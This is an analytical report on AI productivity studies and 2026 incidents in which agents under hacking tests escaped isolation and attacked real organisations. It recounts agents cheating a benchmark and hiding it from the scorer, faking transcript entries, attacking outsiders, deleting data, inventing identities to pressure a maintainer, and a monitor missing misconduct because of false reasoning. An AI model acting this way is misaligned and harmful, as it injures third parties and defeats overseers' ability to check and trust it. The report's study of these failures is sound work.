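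Average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But AI may not have caused the whole increase, since developers chose when to start using it and how much. When He et al. compared changes in each developer's output with changes in their colleagues' output in the same months, their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two other methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

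He and colleagues estimate that a developer's output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after adopting AI and 1.99 times after nine months. A three-month study would have captured only about half of the nine-month gain, which may help explain why earlier studies disagree. They cite experiments in which AI made developers 21–56% faster at isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. At the company they studied, the gain was also much larger in newer code than in older code, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

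The researchers couldn't tell how much of the growth came from better models and how much from developers learning to use them. Three major models came out while use of AI was rising steeply. When the researchers added an imaginary release in August 2025 to their analysis, they found just as large an effect for it. Data like these can show that people are getting more from AI, but not when the models gained a particular ability.

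The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not reverse merged changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure would miss many defects.

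Human review has not declined this sharply at every organization. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor eliminated this gap, so a small number of very productive contributors may account for it.

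### From code to software that people use

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined what happens to the additional code. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. By the time developers had autonomous agents, AI had produced a cumulative 180% increase in the number of code changes they saved. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in the major app stores, but total app use did not increase.

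Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to work that people still have to do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows how restrictive this is. With equal weights on AI's contribution A and human effort H, an elasticity of 0.25 gives output Y as

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

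If AI (A) and human work (H) both start at 1, doubling A raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are only illustrative, but they show how a company could get much better AI and release only slightly more software.

Small gains for an organization therefore don't show that a test overstated the model's ability. An agent may write a good app that nobody downloads because people already have enough apps. To learn whether the model is at fault, researchers have to find out where the work stopped. In the biology trial, the models gave some participants wrong DNA sequences, which held them up. At the software company, requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but needed no more rounds of revision. This suggests a shortage of reviewers' time more than bad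 code, although reviewers who approve changes without comment may also be missing faults.

Organizations sometimes have a good reason to wait, because a model that can do a task may not do it dependably. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, notes that a 50% success rate quickly becomes useless when tasks depend on each other. A model with that rate would complete three tasks in a row only 12.5% of the time, and even one with an 80% rate would do so only 51% of the time. On a benchmark of reasoning and web search, newer models were much more accurate than older ones but hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next. This inconsistency limits the deployed system, and evaluators can miss it if they report only the system's best run.

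The delays inside companies are much less reassuring about misuse. A criminal who uses an agent to break into a network doesn't need a colleague to review the code and can try again when an attempt fails.

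## Incident reports: what systems did that testers had not expected

Field trials measure what researchers set out to measure, but incident reports describe unplanned behavior by AI systems, so they can reveal things that no test covered. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during hacking tests, when AI agents went outside the exercise and attacked real companies or people.

These surprises show that capability tests have fallen behind only when an agent did something its testers thought it couldn't do. If the testers knew about a skill but didn't expect the agent to use it on outsiders, they misjudged how it would behave. If an agent reached the internet because someone had left a connection open, the testers failed to isolate the test. Most of the incidents involved more than one of these problems, and Anthropic has changed its mind about which mattered most in its own cases.

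### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), two models took part. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a protected version. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that protect its released models, as evaluators often do.

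The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a server inside OpenAI. From 8 July, they exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level control over parts of them, and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged its agents, but only for their activity in OpenAI's own network. A day later, investigators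 found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Warning signs had been appearing since May. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden connections. In late June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server. Staff traced an alert on 27 June to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

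The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

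### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded from the investigation the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the company's handling of the incident. METR could therefore check what the agents did during the week of the attack, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

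According to METR, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. One of these agents set up the board on 8 July. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test.

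The agents then spent days trying to hide the cheat. They had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the automatic scorer would check how they obtained their answers. OpenAI apparently never built that check, so the cheat would have worked. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI had suggested in its first reports that they were looking for the solutions.

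One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ended their own runs early because this would give the group information about the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators saw were small and easy to notice, but Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, warns that larger ones might have been harder to detect. Even a modest ability to falsify transcripts is a problem for testing in general, because evaluators use transcripts to check scores. The investigators had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

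Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that talk of "notes" between them was probably a garbled description of something harmless, and that they wanted answer keys. She also had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another or to work so hard at changing their own records. She evaluates AI agents for a living, so her surprise is some evidence that specialists outside the company had underestimated what such a group would do.

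This incident is the strongest candidate for a surprise about capability. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A benchmark that scores each agent on its own task cannot measure this, however difficult the tasks are. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, so the ability can't have been entirely unexpected. The incident is weaker evidence about deployed systems, because OpenAI did not offer the research model to customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part and ran without its usual protections. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the safeguards on its products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

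The same document describes an event on 19 July, when agents based on another internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the server. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, though the company points out that Astra's later training was different.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It found a fourth later, in records the first search had missed. All four occurred in exercises that the testing company Irregular had built for pre-release testing. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.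 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used on released versions.

The oldest case dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the software gave it no way to quit. It then broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated organization and saw one person's private information. Anthropic released the finished Opus 4.6 in February, about six months before anyone found the record of this incident.

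In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Each time, the model recognized that the company was real but continued. It gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data and, according to Anthropic's later account, also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of packages for the programming language Python. To open an account there, it first had to get an email address, which took a long series of attempts. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet it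 saw was a simulation.

In the last case, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

Little in these cases should have surprised anyone who had seen the models' test results. Anthropic says that in the first three incidents Claude used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. By April, the UK AI Security Institute had seen Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. But Anthropic had not foreseen that its models would use such skills on outsiders.

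### Anthropic's revised account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend). It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were attacking simulated targets. Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real target, while the newest model had stopped. Anthropic found this pattern encouraging but warned against concluding much from three cases.

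On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and withdrew much of this account, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize the same evidence as real when shown it without the earlier part of the run. When researchers reran parts of the incidents, the internal research model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

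Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. But the company still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as planned. These explanations are compatible, since the open connection explains how the models reached real systems, and the faults in their reasoning help explain why most of them kept attacking. OpenAI similarly considered the Hugging Face breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

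Anthropic admitted a gap in its tests of model conduct, writing that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder cases, in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business and Mythos Preview looked for users' login details. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one to its pre-release tests.

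METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks and would have ended in early November without an extension. METR published a report on 5 November about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the incident investigation. METR does not appear to have published the investigation's findings, so the revised account is still Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

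Outsiders have checked one part of the account. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and someone who posts online as Boyd independently identified the package that the model had uploaded. Hakan (2026), a journalist who covered the case, confirms in the newsletter *Edition 14* that Boyd was right. This is good evidence that the attack happened as described, but it doesn't show why the model went ahead.

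### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK's AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose, to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters. Seven models tried to solve exercises on two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. Ten of those runs included a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations that went beyond the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

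Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When a volunteer maintainer questioned the code, the agent used fake identities to press for its approval, but the volunteer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents. Later agents found and used those messages. AISI found no evidence that anyone had suffered harm but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

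The institute noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped the runs within an hour and published its findings on 4 August. A second testing company reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

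Programmer and blogger Simon Willison did not share the institute's surprise, calling attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" with internet access on and the filters off. That is a fair criticism of the test's design. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs faulty task instructions led it to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules.

But the set-up can't explain everything. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. And testers could expect an agent to attack something without expecting it to invent people to put pressure on a volunteer. Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty that it had never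 seen in its own evaluations. AISI regarded the episode as the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behavior against a real person without being told to, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

The institute had accepted the risk of giving models internet access because earlier models had behaved well enough with it. It now admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. So its experience with older models had made it too confident about newer ones, much as testers can become too confident when they use the same benchmark for too long.

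Other companies have had such problems too. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face case became public.

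### Misuse of a released product

All of these agents worked without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of what customers can make a released model do. A spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is more direct evidence. Attackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, its publicly available coding agent, against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

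Although the safeguards were on, the attackers got around the model's safety training by claiming to be legitimate security testers and dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Anthropic caught them in mid-September through another safeguard, its monitoring of customers.

Anthropic's tests had already shown that models were rapidly getting better at hacking, and the company had expected attackers to take advantage of this, but it was struck by how quickly they did so on a large scale. The attackers had built their own harness around the model, but they had to allow for it reporting login details that did not work. The tests had therefore detected the underlying skill without establishing how much a well-organized group could accomplish with it.

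### How long discovery took

The table counts days from the start of each event. Where Anthropic gave only a month, the range covers the whole of it.

| Event | Start | Discovery by the developer or tester | Public disclosure | Start to discovery | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign with Claude Code | Not public | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | – | – |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages in training | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May | 5 August | About 14 days | 85 days |
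| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents (earliest) | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August or early September | 9 September | 6–8 months | 221–251 days |
| AISI's runs with internet access | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days | 10 days |

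The attack on Hugging Face and the AISI incident were discovered quickly because a victim noticed or an alarm went off. Anthropic's incidents took months to discover because neither happened. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected anything, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular was looking. In these cases, discovery accounted for most of the delay. Once they knew what had happened, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in one day, Anthropic announced its first three incidents in six days, and AISI announced its incident in seven.

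OpenAI was much slower to disclose the messages between its agents. An internal team noticed them around 26 May, but the company first described them in public ten weeks later, at a security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first disclosure of the message board to 5 August. By then, the attack that might have been prevented was over.

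Organizations outside the industry may also wait a long time to learn of an incident. Australia's government received notice 84 days after an AI system gained access to the portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Anthropic contacted the organizations involved on 27 July, at least 88 days after its earliest April incidents. During such a delay, the people responsible for an affected system don't know to replace stolen passwords or check for damage.

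Some events become public only because outsiders investigate. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until then, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, published in The Straits Times. Incidents that companies keep private have no disclosure date, so the table can't give a typical delay for all incidents.

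### Do the incidents show progress or lag?

People who think testing is catching up can point out that most of these agents were being tested when they caused trouble. OpenAI's research model never reached customers, and the company stopped all work with it on 25 July. AISI caught its own incident within days. Publication also helped, since Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and might otherwise have taken much longer to find the April incidents.

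The reports also led to better tests, which suggests that evaluators are learning from their mistakes. Anthropic can now check new models for the behavior it missed in Mythos 5, and it has set security requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

However, a test's results don't include incidents that happen while it runs, so testers can produce evidence of an incident without learning of it. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, and OpenAI could not have learned from its scores that hundreds of agents were attacking another company. Hugging Face discovered the attack. Anthropic had the evidence of its January incident in its own files but did not learn of the incident while it finished Opus 4.6, released it and moved on to later models.

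For capability testing in particular, the evidence is weaker than the number of incidents suggests, because many of the surprises were about something else.

| Incident | Isolation of the test | Conduct | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about | They attacked another company to help themselves cheat | Hundreds of agents organized long joint projects |
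| Anthropic's four incidents | People had left internet access open by mistake | Most models kept attacking despite signs that the targets were real | Small surprise: the methods were mostly basic |
| AISI's 122 runs | Internet access was deliberate | An agent invented identities to pressure a real person | Some surprise: the deception was unusually sustained |
| Spying campaign | Not a test | The human attackers chose the targets | The model automated more of a real campaign than expected |

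The most consistent surprise in the tests was how the agents behaved. This supports the claim that evaluators poorly predict what AI agents will do, but they may still have measured the agents' hacking skills fairly well. The main evidence for the view that capability tests lag is the Hugging Face attack, where the group achieved more than its members could individually, and the spying campaign, where outsiders built a better harness. In both cases, the testers had evidence of the basic skill but underestimated what people or agents could do with it.

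The isolation failures can also be evidence of capability. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier that the company's engineers had expected to hold, whereas Anthropic's used access that had been left open. Defeating a test's own security demonstrates hacking ability, whether or not it counts toward the agent's score.

Stricter isolation may make capability tests less realistic. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI has since decided to run its evaluations without internet access. That protects the public, but the institute had allowed access because real attackers have it. Agents without it can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool that the evaluators forgot to provide, so the tests may underestimate what the same model could do for a criminal. Evaluators could reduce this risk, at some expense, by supplying copies of websites and tools inside a sealed network.

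## Searches of past records: what is found and what is disclosed

Most of the incidents of 2026 became public between late July and late September, but they did not all happen then. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January and went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic found it because it, like OpenAI, had begun to search its old records much more thoroughly. The number of public incidents therefore depends on how well companies search and what they decide to publish, as well as on what their systems do.

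### What Anthropic searched

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran. For other tests, it generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted a series of larger searches.

| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
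| July 2026 | 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August or early September | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four incidents and nothing else as serious |

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and had a huge number of transcripts, so it relied on an AI agent for the July search. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR's investigation, so the prospect of an outside review helped uncover the fourth incident.

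The July search found three of the four serious incidents that Anthropic now knows of. It missed the fourth because the records chosen for the agent to read did not include it. Choosing the right records is hard in a case like this. The incidents happened because nobody knew that the tests had an open connection, so nobody had a reliable list of the tests to search.

Anthropic then avoided this problem by searching far more widely. The search covered all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and the logs of subagents. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This ruled out about 98% of them, and Claude reviewed the rest.

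### What an AI reviewer can miss

Scanning transcripts for public addresses is a sensible way to look for models that have reached the internet. However, the scan could easily miss an agent that took over another machine inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did, because such a machine often has only a private address. The scan is also not designed to find abilities that testers missed. If a model solved a sealed exercise in a way the exercise's designers thought impossible, the transcript might contain no internet address, in which case Claude would never have reviewed it.

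Claude's part in the search is harder to assess, but Anthropic's tests of a related system suggest how it could fail. A company monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 checks records of AI use for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor classed the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

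Removing the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, however. The monitor caught the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The commands and their results were not enough. A reviewer that reads a model's reasoning may believe a false excuse, but the reasoning may also contain the only clear warning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning should have caught both incidents, though with more false alarms.

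False alarms are a serious problem in a search this large. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check 9,200 of them, and the Mythos 5 transcript alone contains nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed justified warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

### What a clean result proves

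The largest search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But with only four cases, its detection rate could be as low as about 40% (the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval), even if the four were typical. Anthropic also knew about these incidents beforehand, so they were probably easier to find than others would have been.

The value of a clean result depends on that detection rate. If a search finds each serious incident with probability d, the chance that it misses all of m further incidents is

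(1 − d)^m

If the search detects 80% of incidents, it would miss two further incidents only 4% of the time, so a clean result would be good evidence against them. If it detects 40%, it would miss both 36% of the time, and would miss even five about 8% of the time. These figures hold only if the search misses each incident independently. If several models had written the same kind of false excuse as Mythos 5, the reviewer might have missed all of them for the same reason.

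Anthropic also claims only that it found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which leaves room for milder ones. In August, a check of recent internal tests had found several faulty set-ups that models had exploited, though none led to an attack on outside systems. Anthropic can also learn little from its own files about tests that outsiders run and record themselves, such as those in which AISI caught Mythos 5 using fake identities.

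The clean result is still fairly reassuring about serious intrusions in Anthropic's own tests, because the company searched so many records and looked for exactly this kind of event. It is much weaker evidence about deployed systems, because the records Anthropic lists come mainly from testing and training.

### How reports can rise when the rate doesn't

The expected number of public incidents is the product of four quantities:

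reported incidents = runs × rate per run × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The last of these is the chance that a company discloses an incident it has detected. Suppose that agents attack an outsider in one of every 20,000 runs. In the first year, a company makes 100,000 runs, detects 10% of the incidents and discloses half of those it detects. The table compares that year with three scenarios for the second year.

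| Year | Runs | Rate per run | Incidents | Detected | Disclosed | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Next year: more runs, better searching, full disclosure | 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 16 |
| Next year: only the rate changes | 100,000 | 1 in 312.5 | 320 | 10% | 50% | 16 |
| Next year: as in the second row, with agents that behave better | 400,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |

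In the second row, agents are no more likely to attack, but reports rise 64-fold because the company makes four times as many runs, is eight times as likely to detect an incident and is twice as likely to disclose it. The same rise could come from agents that are 64 times as likely to attack. The public would see 16 reports in either case, but 4 incidents would go unreported in the first and 304 in the second. The last row shows that reports can rise steeply even while agents become less likely to attack.

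The public would also probably hear of no incidents in the first year, because when the expected number of reports is 0.25, the chance of none is about 78%. A jump from no reports to 16 would then look like the start of a new problem, even though five incidents had already happened.

To find out which version is true, outsiders need to know at least the number of runs and the detection rate. A company could measure the detection rate by planting made-up incidents in its records and counting how many a search finds. The incident rate depends on the test environment as well as the model. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. If companies fixed those, the incident rate would fall without any change in the models.

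### Which runs should count?

Anthropic's July figures put the rate of such attacks at six runs in 141,006, or one in 23,501. The total counts runs in which Anthropic thought that Claude "could have obtained" internet access. In most of them, the connection may have been closed or the model may never have found it. Claude couldn't have attacked a real company in such runs, so including them makes it look better behaved than the evidence justifies.

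Anthropic's rate should be calculated using only the runs that had open internet access. If those were 1% of the total, the rate would be about one in 235, and if they were 0.1%, it would be about one in 24. AISI knew that all 122 of its runs had open access, and agents took unauthorized actions in ten of them, or about one in 12. AISI used different exercises and a mixture of models, and it counted some milder actions, so its rate can't simply replace Anthropic's. But it shows how high the rate can be when every run has access.

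Choosing a larger denominator can make almost any safety record look good. Anthropic found seven runs with serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. This rate was thousands of times lower than in July because the company had added huge numbers of transcripts from tasks in which an attack on an outsider was unlikely or impossible, not because its models had become that much safer.

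Open access may still be too broad a category. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to real systems only after it had failed to reach its target or find what it was looking for. Mythos 5, the exception, reached the internet near the start of its run. The runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and an agent that solves its exercise in ten minutes has little reason to look elsewhere. The number of incidents per hour of unsuccessful work might therefore predict future incidents better than the number per run.

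The numerator has a similar problem, because the six runs were not independent. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which shared the name of its fictional target. If Irregular had invented a different name, Anthropic might have found two runs instead of six.

### One disclosure leads to another

Many of the disclosures in 2026 resulted from earlier ones. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how quickly similar incidents at other companies came to light after OpenAI's did.

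| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an unknown AI agent. | The company's own detection |
| 21 July | OpenAI reports that its models were responsible. | Alerts and stolen credentials in its records |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents. | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| By 30 July | OpenAI adds four affected services. | More work on the Hugging Face case |
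| 4 August | AISI reports its own incident. | A security alarm during the tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident. | Transcripts collected for METR |
| 16 September | OpenAI reports six more cases. | Announced with a new reporting policy |
| 25 September | OpenAI reports agents' activity on US government websites. | Its continuing review |

*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered the four additional services, which were part of the same incident as Hugging Face. OpenAI's review of that incident also found other cases of agents escaping from tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which cited Reuters. A careless count could therefore treat one incident as several, or mistake newly discovered escapes for new ones.

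AISI's incident is the main exception, because an alarm revealed it during the tests. So it is better evidence that such behavior was happening in July than an older case discovered that month would be.

Anthropic's four cases are not fully independent, because all of them came from Irregular's exercises. They can show how several models behave when somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, but not how often such mistakes occur at other testing companies, where perhaps nobody has looked for them.

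Public incident reports usually omit details that outsiders need to compare them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list kept by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. By 30 October, the list contained 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Only 12% of the reports gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. Without the model's name, nobody can tell whether newer models cause more incidents than older ones.

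Among these disclosed cases, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so incident counts for recent months will always be too low. The latest incident on the list took place in September. If October's incidents take as long to be disclosed, half of them will remain unknown until at least December.

### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could make disclosure depend less on companies' choices, but they did not do so for the largest incident of the year. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

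The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government testers. GovAI treats this as evidence of gaps in the existing rules and recommends seven changes, including reporting near misses, covering incidents during training and internal use, and specifying which data developers must keep. It also proposes a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

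A rule on keeping data would raise the chance of detection, because nobody can search a deleted transcript. Legal protection would raise the chance of disclosure, and including near misses would widen the definition of an incident. If lawmakers adopted all three changes, reports should increase the following year even if the systems and their behavior stayed the same. Statisticians would therefore have to start a new series instead of comparing the new figures with those from 2026.

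New York's RAISE Act has different gaps. Matias and Zhang argue that the law defines the models it covers by the resources used to train them, although the risk from an agent also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also think the law gives some organizations a reason not to report, and that there are no agreed standards for what a report should contain.

Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because the developer doesn't see what people do with their own copies. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, no developer would have a transcript to search. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the companies that deploy a model as well as the one that trained it.

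Outside investigators don't always solve the problem of selective disclosure either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The assessment covered the speed of research, not incidents. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it, whereas readers of an ordinary company report usually can't tell how much is missing.

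### Tens of thousands of unpublished episodes

On 26 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which a model had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping from a test environment, hijacking a website or trying to avoid a monitor. Some happened in tests and others in the real world, and many had not become public. The article's sources expected the total to grow.

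The number is alarming, but the article does not name the people who provided it. Some of the episodes come from tests in which companies deliberately try to make models misbehave. The total also includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.
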